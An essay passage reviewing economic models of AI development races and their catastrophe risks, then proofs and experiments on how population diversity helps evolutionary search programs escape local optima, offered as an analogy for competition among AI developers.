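*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose technical knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A disaster is worse for both states than losing.

In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20 per cent the leader can as well. A research breakthrough that lowered the danger from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the total risk, because neither state would still have a reason to hold back. Once both states would deploy anyway, further safety improvements reduce the risk.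 Bitter rivals would both deploy even at higher levels of danger, so safety research is more likely to help them.

A lead can make a race safer or more dangerous. If enmity is moderate, or if the state behind has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, that state waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. If the state behind is a bitter rival with workable technology, it gambles because it has little other hope of winning, and the leader may then hurry to finish before the rival causes a disaster. In that case, the danger falls if the rival catches up. People playing a simpler race game also took more risks when they fell behind, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

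The number of developers alone is a poor guide to danger, because the risk also depends on how far apart they are. In a version of the model with three states, Stafford and colleagues find that two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader. They still suspect that extra competitors usually add risk, because each has less hope of winning by waiting.

The effect of information also depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. When states learn one another's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and compete less, while others find that they are close and cut safety sharply. In their model, public information is safer than private information except in highly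 decisive races. The Armstrong model is as decisive as a race can be, because the highest score always wins, so its finding that information can increase danger may not apply to markets where second place is valuable.

### How fast labs race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast labs choose to develop AI. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The race begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Going slower leaves more time to learn about safety, so each lab weighs the danger avoided by another month's delay against what it loses by waiting.

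If one rule bound all the labs, that cost would be just r, the rate at which they discount later income. For a lab racing on its own account, it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly arriving a month earlier improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second reflects the prize it might lose to rivals. With three labs and Gan's numbers, the terms are 0.75 and 7.5 per cent a month. Together they are 33 times the 0.25 per cent that would apply under a common rule.

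In Gan's model, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance. The chance is 53 per cent with two racing labs and 81 per cent with four or five, which are already putting all the computing power they can into research. These figures are not forecasts, because the 75 per cent is an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would race at the scenario's speed. The comparison between different numbers of labs is more informative, but it assumes that an extra lab adds no danger if every lab keeps to the same pace. When Gan instead assumes that each new lab adds its own danger, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one lab to five.

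Requiring more safety work has a limited effect because the labs use some of the added safety to go faster. Raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent reduces the risk from 75 to 54 per cent. Publishing every discovery immediately would reduce the risk far more. No lab could get ahead, and Gan finds that all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. But they would then share a single body of technology and lose much of their technical diversity. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also read the discoveries.

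*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry whose total resources stay fixed as the number of firms grows. In the model, adding firms leads each one to spend a larger share of its resources on speed, which increases the danger. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can improve safety below the critical number but reduces it above that number.

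*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning to its limit. If a rival will deploy anyway, a firm faces the same catastrophe whether it moves first or second. The loss cancels out when the firm compares its options, however large it is, so even a near-disaster wouldn't slow the race. The result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. A firm whose restraint would lead others to hold back still has a reason to care about the catastrophe.

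The models differ on whether one firm's restraint leads its rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that rivals do slow down when a firm makes a believable commitment to do so. In Gan's main case, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown and respond only partly to a large one. When Gan assumes a smaller prize, rivals speed up.

### Rivals who can watch each other

In most of these models, firms choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can observe each other and change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b.

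In the simplest case, the rate of disaster is a constant h whenever the leader is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b). When h is below that figure, the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint, because either would do better by racing. If a firm's rival will race regardless, racing too adds (1 − g)a to the growth of the firm's profits, so mutual racing can continue until h exceeds that larger figure. With g = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the firms could settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects of the other.

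Restraint can last because each firm sees when the other speeds up and can respond. If new models stay secret inside a company for long enough before release, a firm that speeds up can build a large lead before its rival notices, and restraint may break down. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about internal capabilities, whereas Armstrong and his colleagues found that ignorance was safer. The findings differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once and can't punish anyone. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it cannot show whether restraint would survive among twenty developers, where there would be many more firms to watch.

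### Rivals with similar technology

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two competing firms whose AI systems tend to share the same faults. Each firm decides whether to release its product now or test it first. If the product proves unsafe after release, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half the market when its rival enters.

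The advantage of being first matters only if both products are safe, since an unsafe rival would be out of the market anyway. If each product has a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe, both are safe 25 per cent of the time when their faults are independent, and 50 per cent of the time when their technologies are identical. Being first is therefore valuable twice as often when the technologies are identical, so firms are more tempted to rush. Developers of near-identical models could therefore race harder than developers of varied ones.

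Having similar technologies can also make firms too slow to release. If tests are unreliable and the technologies are identical, each firm can learn whether its own product is safe by watching the other's release, so each may wait for the other to take the risk. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms go from rushing to waiting for each other. When the chance is high enough, neither firm would release early even if they were cooperating.

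### How realistic the assumptions are

Races are most dangerous when second place is worth little. If arriving early matters half as much as in Gan's main case, the risk with three labs falls from 75 to 49 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the winner's advantage as a variable and argues that countries might choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Winner-takes-all models probably overstate the pressure on companies in an ordinary software market, where rivals can coexist for years. These models fit better if small leads become decisive, as MacAskill expects.

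Safety work doesn't always slow developers down either. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that the argument needs only a weaker assumption, that safety work adds less to speed than other ways of spending the money. The size of this gap greatly affects the risk. In the Armstrong model, with enmity at 1 and capabilities public, halving the speed lost to a given level of safety would lower the risk from 67 to 42 per cent for two teams and from 83 to 67 per cent for five.

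Drug companies compete fiercely without abandoning safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits legal liability, regulators who require tests before sale, and doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. It finds these mechanisms weak or missing for AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that a company's business model can raise or lower its customers' demand for safety. A hospital buying a diagnostic system may well insist on evidence that a person using a free chatbot would never request.

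Choi and his co-authors model how much liability a firm should face. If consumers gain three times as much from a safe product as the firm earns, the firm should pay a quarter of any harm. It would then weigh its profit against its liability in the same proportion as society weighs total benefit against total harm. Even with this liability, two competing firms might rush for the first-mover advantage. Liability also cannot deter a permanent catastrophe in the usual way, because no company could pay for the harm and there might be no court left to enforce payment.

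### If the winner's lead is permanent

If the winner of the race can never lose its lead, a race among five developers leaves the world with one ruler, just as a single developer would. In the Armstrong model with µ = 1 and e = 1, a lone developer avoids disaster, but two rivals avoid it only a third of the time. Adding the second developer would have to triple the chance that a safe winner has good values just to offset the added danger. Nothing in the model would cause that increase, because the most capable team wins and capability is unrelated to good values.

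A second developer adds much less risk under gentler assumptions. With µ = 5, e = 0.5 and private information, for example, the risk is 3 per cent. A real monopolist might also be careless, even without a rival. But if the lead is permanent, any benefit from extra developers has to come from something the race models leave out, such as rivals exposing one another's faults before anyone wins.

If a lead is only temporary, the prize is smaller, so developers have less reason to cut corners, and the losers survive to compete with the winner or correct its mistakes. Having many developers is therefore most useful as a safeguard in the same conditions that make racing less dangerous. Some mistakes would still be irreversible. The firms that Choi and his colleagues study learn from an early release because they can withdraw a faulty product, but what they learn is worthless if nobody can withdraw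 the product.

Temporary leads also mean repeated races. A 5 per cent risk of irreversible disaster in each of twenty generations of AI compounds to a 64 per cent risk overall, unless safety improves along the way. But repetition also lets rivals restrain one another, because a firm that cheats in one round can expect the others to speed up in the next. This threat does not deter a developer that expects to win permanently, since it expects no next round.

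## Proofs about when a search population escapes a local optimum

The race models estimate how much extra competitors reduce safety. But a variety of competitors might also help the field escape a bad position that everyone has settled into. No theorem covers this for companies, but computer scientists have proved when it happens in simple search programs. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) collects such proofs for programs like the one with a hundred walkers in the fog, which are called evolutionary algorithms.

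The proofs estimate how the number of rounds a program needs grows with the size of the problem, n. When n is 100, a program that needs n² rounds finishes after 10,000, while one that needs 2ⁿ rounds takes about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to run. A population that needs that many rounds to escape a local optimum is effectively locked in, even though escape is still possible in principle.

### Two equal hills

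The survey begins with a problem called TwoMax. Each candidate solution is a string of n bits, and its fitness is

TwoMax(x) = max(number of ones, number of zeros)

With 100 bits, a string with 50 ones has the lowest possible fitness, 50, while the string of all ones and the string of all zeros both have fitness 100. The landscape has two equally high hills with a valley between them. A single climber reaches one of the tops quickly, in roughly n log n rounds for a string of n bits. It is harder for a population to end up with a member on each top. Because the hills are equal, TwoMax tests whether a population can keep an alternative that is just as good as the one that happened to get ahead.

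The basic program, the (μ+1) evolutionary algorithm, holds μ strings of n bits. In each round it picks one string at random and copies it, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, so one bit changes on average. If the copy is at least as fit as the least fit string, it replaces that string.

Without further protection, one hill almost always takes over, at least in populations that are small compared with n/log n, where n is the length of each string. Suppose a string of all zeros appears while other strings are still climbing towards all ones. About 37 per cent of its copies have no bits changed, and each perfect copy replaces the least fit member. The process speeds up as more of the parents come from the top of that hill. In this premature convergence, selection removes the strings on the other hill only because they have not climbed as far yet. To get the lost hill back in one step, the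 program would have to flip every bit at once, which for 30 bits has a chance of about one in 2 × 10⁴⁴.

Refusing any copy that is identical to an existing member also fails in populations that are small compared with √n. The string of all zeros has n neighbours that differ from it in a single bit, and all of them have fitness n − 1. They are at least as fit as any member still climbing the other hill, so they fill the population much as exact copies would, and all the members end up on the same hill even though no two are identical.

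A stricter rule allows only one member at each level of fitness, and a newcomer replaces any member with the same fitness. This rule still fails to keep both hills occupied if the population size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 100 bits and the population has already reached the all-zeros top. A string with 96 zeros can produce one with 95 by flipping any of the 96. On the other hill, a string with 94 ones can produce one with 95 only by flipping one of its 6 zeros. Stepping down to fitness 95 is thus 16 times as easy as stepping up to it, and strings from the hill whose top was reached first gradually replace those on the other.

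### Protecting each line of descent

Deterministic crowding changes only which strings compete with each other. Each new string competes with its own parent and replaces it if the new string is at least as fit. A string therefore cannot displace one from a different line of descent, so the μ lineages climb independently.

The chance of success follows directly. Each lineage is equally likely to end on either hill. Whichever hill one lineage reaches, the other μ − 1 all end on the same one with probability (1/2)^(μ−1), so

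probability of reaching both hills = 1 − 2^(−μ+1)

This probability is 50 per cent for two lineages, 94 per cent for five and 99.8 per cent for ten. More lineages take longer, since the program has to improve μ of them instead of one. Crowding also preserves only the hills that some lineage happens to climb. If every lineage starts on the same slope, crowding gives them almost no way to reach the other slope.

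Lineages need protection from one another, but protection goes too far if it also weakens selection between each lineage and its own earlier versions. In probabilistic crowding, the newcomer again competes only with its parent, but each wins with a probability proportional to its fitness. A string with fitness 51 then beats a parent with fitness 50 only 50.5 per cent of the time, so the lineages hardly climb. *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2022) reports that this rule gets no population significantly closer to a peak than random guessing would.

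The 2022 paper itself is about a rule that protects lineages less completely. The program draws w members at random, and the newcomer competes with the one it most resembles, usually a member on its own hill. But suppose only one of ten members remains on the second hill, and w is 3. In one round out of a thousand, all three draws land on that member, and a newcomer from the other hill can eliminate it. A run with 100 bits takes thousands of rounds, so this will probably happen. With μ members and n bits, the rule works if w is at least 2.5 × μ × ln n, which is 115 draws for ten members and 100 bits. If the program draws without putting members back, w only needs to be μ, because the program then compares each newcomer with every member.

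### Penalising crowds

Fitness sharing protects rare solutions by reducing the fitness of members that resemble one another:

shared fitness of x = f(x) / Σ sh(x, y)

Here f(x) is the ordinary fitness, and the sum runs over all members y, including x itself. The similarity sh(x, y) is 1 when x and y have the same number of ones, and falls linearly to 0 as the difference grows to n/2.

With only two members, the rule fails more than half the time, so it does worse than crowding with two lineages. Both members may start on the same hill and stay there. Even if they start on different hills, the penalty may be too weak to keep the less fit one. For example, two strings of 100 bits might have 60 and 48 ones, and the first might produce a copy with 61. Their ordinary fitnesses are 60, 52 and 61. Sharing reduces these to 21.9, 20.8 and 22.4, so the program discards the string with 48 ones, which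 is the only one on its hill.

With three or more members, fitness sharing always finds both hills within a reasonable expected time, even if every member starts on the same one. Once two members have reached the all-ones top, the third has a higher shared fitness further down the slope. With 80 ones it is 80/(1 + 0.6 + 0.6), or about 36, and with 60 ones it is 60/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or about 43. The third member therefore moves down into the valley, where it can start up the other hill. This means fitness sharing can bring back an alternative that the population has lost, which crowding cannot do.

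However, if a two-member population produces two offspring per round instead of one, it almost always ends up stuck on one hill. Several similar offspring produced together can reduce one another's fitness so much that a whole cluster dies out.

Clearing is a harsher version of the same idea. In each neighbourhood, the program keeps the fitness of the fittest member or members and sets the rest to zero. Steps then don't change the losers' fitness, so they drift at random, and some eventually cross the valley. In *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism*, Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018) prove that this works on TwoMax if the neighbourhoods are wide and the population has at least n²/4 members for each winner allowed per neighbourhood. With one winner and n = 100 bits, that means 2,500 members, whereas fitness sharing needs three.

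In small populations, the winner's offspring resemble it, keep appearing, and repeatedly replace the strings that have drifted furthest. The 2018 paper proves that clearing fails for this reason in populations of up to n/(4 log³ n) that start as close relatives of one winner. That limit is below two members for strings shorter than about 25,000 bits, so the gap between the sizes known to fail and those known to work is wide. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt conjecture that a population proportional to n would be enough.

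The results of clearing also depend heavily on which strings count as neighbours. If strings with the same number of ones are neighbours, a population of n + 1 finds both tops and solves every other problem in which fitness depends only on the number of ones. If only identical strings are neighbours, clearing only bans duplicates, and small populations end up on one hill.

### Keeping stepping stones

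The goal in TwoMax is for a population to keep two good solutions. People often want only the best solution, and diversity can help find it by keeping solutions that look poor but lead to better ones. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares the basic program with MAP-Elites, which sorts solutions into cells by some feature and keeps the best one in each cell. Both programs use the same population size and mutations, and the only difference is that in MAP-Elites a new solution competes within its own cell.

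Their example amounts to placing guard posts. Imagine 110 hubs and 190 villages, with a road between every hub and every village. Each post covers all the roads that meet at its location, and there is money for 110 posts. Posts at all the hubs would cover all 20,900 roads, whereas posts at 110 villages would cover only 12,100. Yet the village plan is a local optimum, because moving i posts from villages to hubs changes the number of covered roads by i² − 30i. This is negative when i is between 1 and 29 and zero when i is 30, so an improvement requires moving at least 31 posts at once.

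MAP-Elites keeps the best plan for each number of posts. The best plan with one post puts it at a hub, the best with two uses two hubs, and the program can reach the plan with 110 hubs by adding one post at a time. Every intermediate plan covers fewer roads than the finished one, so a program that compared all plans regardless of size might discard the intermediate ones. For any problem of this kind with diminishing returns, MAP-Elites reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible value in a reasonable expected time. Bossek and Sudholt (2023) had proved this guarantee for a slightly different version in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*.

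The basic program needs exponential time on average in the example, but the proof relies on a starting population in which one plan is already at the village optimum and every other plan is over budget. With the numbers above, the chance of such a start is below one in 10³⁰. Escape would then take so long that even this tiny chance makes the average exponential. Qian and his co-authors therefore prove that the basic program has no good guarantee on its average running time, but they don't prove that an ordinary run gets stuck.

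### Groups that search separately

Another way to slow a takeover is to split the population into separate groups with occasional migration between them, which programmers call an island model. This has a great advantage when a search involves a series of choices and any wrong one leads to a dead end.

LOLZ is a problem built to have this structure. It divides the string into blocks that the program must complete from left to right. Fitness in a block depends on how many identical bits it starts with, so 111010 and 000110 both count as 3. But zeros count only up to a fixed cap, while ones count all the way to the end of the block. The next block counts only once the current one is all ones. A climber that has collected zeros up to the cap can switch to ones only by flipping all of those zeros at once.

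A single climber gets each block right about half the time, so its chance of getting ten blocks right is one in 1,024. A single population of moderate size does no better, because its members soon all descend from whichever string got ahead and make the same choice. Isolated groups help only a little. With 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets every block right is 9 per cent for ten blocks and 0.01 per cent for twenty.

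Groups that exchange solutions at the right moments can continue the search. About half choose wrongly on each block, and migration then replaces their solutions with copies from groups that chose correctly. If 100 groups chose independently, and every group that chose wrongly could receive a correct solution after each block, the search would fail only if all 100 chose wrongly on the same block. The probability of that is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for any given block.

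Migration has to be timed carefully. Before the zeros reach their cap, a string that starts with zeros may be slightly fitter, and migration would then replace a promising solution with one that will get stuck. Once the ones have passed the cap, strings that start with ones are fitter. But migration also copies the bits of later blocks, so many groups would start the next block the same way if they reached it immediately. The groups become independent again only because those bits don't affect fitness yet, so mutations change the bits freely and leave them close to random after a long enough separation.

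Sudholt proves that with n^(5/3) rounds between exchanges, the groups almost certainly finish within about n² rounds. However, the theorem allows at most n^(1/6)/16 blocks, so it applies to two or more blocks only when the string is more than a billion bits long. Shorter strings may behave the same way, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

It also matters who sends solutions to whom. Frahnow and Kötzing (2018), in *Ring Migration Topology Helps Bypassing Local Optima*, study a fork where two improvements are equally easy to find. One is the best solution, and the other is a dead end that is slightly less fit. If every group sends its solution to every other, the first group to reach the dead end can pull in all the rest. In a ring, where groups send solutions only to their neighbours, the dead end spreads slowly, and a distant group has time to find the better solution, which then spreads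 in its turn. If each improvement requires flipping two particular bits out of 100, getting every group to the best solution takes about 10⁸ trials for a lone climber, 10⁶ for fully connected groups and 10⁴ for a ring. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

### When frequent exchange wastes the groups

LOLZ needs repeated exchange because it has many choices. With a single choice, exchange may be useless or harmful. *Analysis of Speedups in Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization* (Lässig and Sudholt, 2011) shows this with the Eulerian-cycle problem, the task of finding a round trip that uses every link in a network exactly once. The network in the paper has two loops that meet at one junction, with m links in total. The program builds a walk by adding links at either end.

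When the walk first reaches the junction, three links can extend it. Two lead into the other loop, and from there the program finishes after about m³ rounds. The third closes the current loop too early, and the program must then rotate that loop, link by link, until it starts and ends at the junction. This takes about m⁴ rounds because all positions of the loop are equally fit, so the program rotates it back and forth at random.

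If λ groups work alone for at least m³ rounds, they choose independently, and the chance that all of them choose wrongly is at most 3^(−λ). The expected time is then of the order

m³ + 3^(−λ) × m⁴

With 100 links, the right choice takes about a million rounds and the wrong one about 100 million, ignoring constants. Wrong choices therefore add an average of 33 million rounds with one group, but only about 0.4 million with five.

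Frequent exchange removes nearly all of this gain. The first group to reach the junction may choose wrongly and send its walk to every other group before they have chosen. All the groups then rotate the same closed loop, and doing so independently shortens the wait by at most a factor of about log λ for λ groups, or roughly seven for a thousand groups.

A better way of changing solutions can make diversity unnecessary. If the program adds links only at the start of the walk, a closed loop can rotate in only one direction instead of moving randomly back and forth. The program then finishes in about m² rounds, whether the groups exchange solutions often or never.

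Slow exchange does not always help, either. When a problem has no dead ends, delay just leaves groups working from outdated solutions. Lässig and Sudholt prove better bounds on running time for sorting a list and finding shortest routes when every group is connected to every other than when the groups form a ring.

A program can also adjust the migration interval as it runs. *Design and Analysis of Schemes for Adapting Migration Intervals* (Mambrini and Sudholt, 2015) lengthens the interval while nothing improves and shortens it after an improvement. According to *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018), in some cases this requires less communication than any fixed interval without making the search much slower. But the scheme is designed to reduce communication, not to avoid dead ends. At Frahnow and Kötzing's fork, reaching the dead end would count as an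 improvement, so the program would shorten the interval and spread the dead-end solution sooner.

### Combining different solutions

So far, each new string has had one parent. Many programs also use crossover, in which a new string takes some of its bits from one parent and the rest from another. Differences between members can then help the population escape a local optimum, even when all of them are stuck at the same height.

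In the Jump problem, the best string is all ones, but strings close to it have very low fitness. The population gathers at strings with k zeros, and a mutation has to flip all k of them at once to reach the best string. With 100 bits and k = 4, the chance of this is at most about one in 100 million. If two such strings have their zeros all in different places, they differ at 2k places, and at each of these one of them has a one. Crossover that picks each bit at random from either parent then produces the best string with probability 2^(−2k), or one in 256 for k = 4.

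Crossover between identical parents only copies them, so it needs some variety in the population. Mutation and crossover together produce some variety without any special rule, and Sudholt reports that even this makes the search faster. Rules that push the strings further apart help much more when k is small. *Asymptotical Analysis of the $(1+(\lambda,\lambda))$ GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (Eremeev and Topchii, 2026) tightens the bounds on how long one such algorithm needs to cross the gap in Jump.

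### When the problem changes

Diversity might be most useful when the best solution changes. If one hill in TwoMax grew taller than the other, a population with members on both could move to it at once, while a population only on the shorter hill would have to cross the valley. But few proofs about changing problems existed when Sudholt wrote the survey, and those proofs show that protection suited to one problem may fail on another.

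In the Balance problem, the goal is to build an unbroken run of ones in the first half of the string. The second half offers smaller rewards, which start with ones and switch between ones and zeros every τ rounds. If more than 87.5 per cent or fewer than 12.5 per cent of the bits in the second half are ones, the string is in a trap, separated from the goal by a band of zero fitness. Collecting ones in any order is easier than building an unbroken run, so when the rewards switch slowly, a population without protection tends to end up in a trap before it completes the run.

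| Rule | TwoMax | Balance with slow switching |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Fails | Fails |
| No identical strings | Fails | Fails |
| No equal fitness | Fails | Succeeds with a large enough population |
| Deterministic crowding | Succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−μ+1) | Fails |
| Fitness sharing | Succeeds with three or more members | Two members, with crowding: succeeds about half the time or more, but can get stuck forever |

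Crowding fails on Balance because the same small rewards lead every lineage towards a trap. Keeping lineages independent protects against bad luck, but it does much less when the same rewards mislead all of them. If each of ten independent lineages had a 99 per cent chance of falling into a trap, all ten would do so about 90 per cent of the time. Ten AI developers under the same commercial pressure would have the same weakness.

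The ban on equal fitness, which does not help on TwoMax, works here because it limits how many strings a trap can hold. Once the traps contain one string at each of their fitness levels, a new string there can only replace one that is already inside. The rest of the population can then build the run of ones. This requires more than n − 2(√n − 1) members, or more than 82 for 100 bits, but it works however often the rewards switch.

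The Maze problem is a better test of keeping up with change. Its best solution moves step by step along a path from all ones to all zeros. During each phase, the best solution alternates between the new point and the previous one. If a climber is on the previous point when the phase ends, it loses the path as the best solution moves on, and drifts back towards the start.

Separate groups end the phase in different places. If each falls behind half the time, the chance that all of 20 groups fall behind in the same phase is about one in a million, and exchanging solutions at the start of the next phase puts those that fell behind back on the path. In *A Runtime Analysis of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Optimization*, Lissovoi and Witt (2017) prove that a number of groups proportional to log n can follow the target if the interval between exchanges is well chosen. If the groups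 exchange solutions in every round, even almost n of them lose the target. But the successful groups exchange just as the target moves, so whoever sets the interval has to know when it will move.

### The conditions for escape

In the proofs where diversity leads to an escape, something limits which members of the population can displace which others. The limit may be a rule about which members compete, a penalty for crowding together, or the separation between groups. Without such a limit, having many members is not enough in the populations the theorems cover. Those populations are fairly small, though, and a very large one might keep members on both hills without a limit.

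Members also have to differ in a way that matters for the problem. On TwoMax, they must be on different hills, and many variants of one hilltop are not enough. Spreading them across fitness levels helps on Balance but not on TwoMax. The researchers could choose the right measure of diversity because they had designed the landscapes. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem may not know which differences will turn out to matter.

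When a search involves a series of choices, groups need to exchange solutions, but only after results have shown which choices were good. Groups that never exchange solutions each eventually make a mistake they cannot undo, while constant exchange spreads one group's mistake to every group. If a mistake shows up only after several further choices, there may be no interval between exchanges that is both long enough to reveal it and short enough to rescue the groups that made it.

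These proofs are about problems that researchers built to isolate a single difficulty. The Eulerian-cycle problem is a natural one, but it already has a fast specialised method, and Lässig and Sudholt use it only to study how general search programs behave. In nearly all the proofs, the program measures fitness without error and can keep strings that fall behind without penalty. The programmer also enforces the protective rule from outside, so the first string to reach the top cannot remove it, whereas a dominant company might remove such a rule.

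## Experiments with search programs, and their limits as evidence about companies

The proofs cover problems simple enough to analyse exactly. On messier problems, researchers use ablations, in which they run a search program with and without the mechanism that keeps its candidate solutions diverse and compare the results. Some recent programs use language models to write the candidate solutions, and a few search for better AI agents.

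### Searching for novelty

A search program that favors candidates closer to its goal can get stuck near the goal without reaching it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) demonstrates this with small neural networks evolved to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In the ordinary version of the search, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal. A robot that entered a dead end near the goal could therefore score higher than one halfway along the correct route.

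Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards robots for finishing where few others have finished:

novelty of x = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places where other robots finished, and dist is the squared distance to each. If k is 3 and those places are 1, 2 and 3 units away, the novelty is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. If they are 10, 11 and 12 units away, the novelty is about 122. An archive records the most novel finishing places, so robots gain little novelty by returning to them.

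The table gives the number of runs in which a robot reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty search | Aiming for the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the hard maze, aiming for the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. Even on the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials, about a third of the 56,334 needed when aiming for the goal.

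The outer walls were essential to this success. They limited where a robot could finish, so it had to learn to navigate to reach somewhere new. With two walls gone, robots could wander off into empty space and always end up somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. AI companies could likewise differ in endless ways that have nothing to do with harmful lock-in, such as their prices or the tone of their chatbots.

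### Keeping the best of each kind

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, the program that keeps the best solution in each cell. In one test, the program searched for a neural network that could tell from eight pixels whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right. It sorted networks into cells by their connection cost and by how modular they were. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm given the same number of trials, even though that algorithm searched only for the single best network.

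Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestry of four of the final networks. Their ancestors often came from distant cells, so a good network of one kind could descend from networks of a very different kind. All four descended from the same random network. MAP-Elites thus preserves different kinds of solution but not necessarily different lineages. By analogy, a field of AI models with one common ancestor could still become diverse if something kept the different kinds apart.

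The second test used simulated robots made of soft blocks and measured fitness by how far they moved in ten seconds. In earlier work with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, most of the robots within each run ended up looking alike, and they rarely used the stiff, bone-like material. MAP-Elites, which sorted the robots into 16,384 cells by size and share of bone, produced far more kinds of robot.

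The fastest robot MAP-Elites found, however, was not significantly faster than the ordinary program's. In the cells that each program filled, MAP-Elites' robots were also further from the best known for that cell than the ordinary program's were, probably because MAP-Elites spread its trials over many cells while the ordinary program concentrated on a few. Mouret and Clune expected longer runs to close this gap, but they called their data preliminary, and some runs had not finished.

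### Programs that write programs

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that applies islands, meaning groups that search separately, to programs written by a language model. The language model receives two programs from one island and writes a third. An automatic evaluator scores the new program, which then joins the same island. Every four hours, FunSearch deletes all the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands with the best program from a surviving island.

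One task was to find a large set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. FunSearch found a set of 512, a new record, but in only 4 of 140 runs. The islands within each run therefore did not make success likely, and at that rate an even chance of success requires about 24 independent runs. On an easier task, packing items into bins, every run beat the standard methods, so repeating the search was more valuable on the harder problem. Chance alone led the same model to search differently in each run, so the repeated runs did not need different developers.

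*AlphaEvolve*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes a later system that draws on both islands and MAP-Elites. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that no one had improved on for 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in 75 per cent and improved on it in 20 per cent.

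Those successes alone do not show how much the diversity contributed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system and compares it with a plainer evolutionary search on the same kinds of problem. The plainer version needed more than twice as many trials to match the full system at packing 26 circles into a square. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve. In further ablations, MAP-Elites and the choice of which islands exchange solutions were both important, but the full system also had other added components.

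### Removing the archive

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used an archive to improve AI agents that rewrite their own code. The search starts with one coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, the program picks an agent from the archive, has it modify its own code and tests the new version on programming tasks. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. The underlying language model stays the same.

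The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and c is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no offspring gets 0.12, so the program is more than twice as likely to pick the weaker agent.

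The next table shows the share of tasks that the resulting agents solved on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

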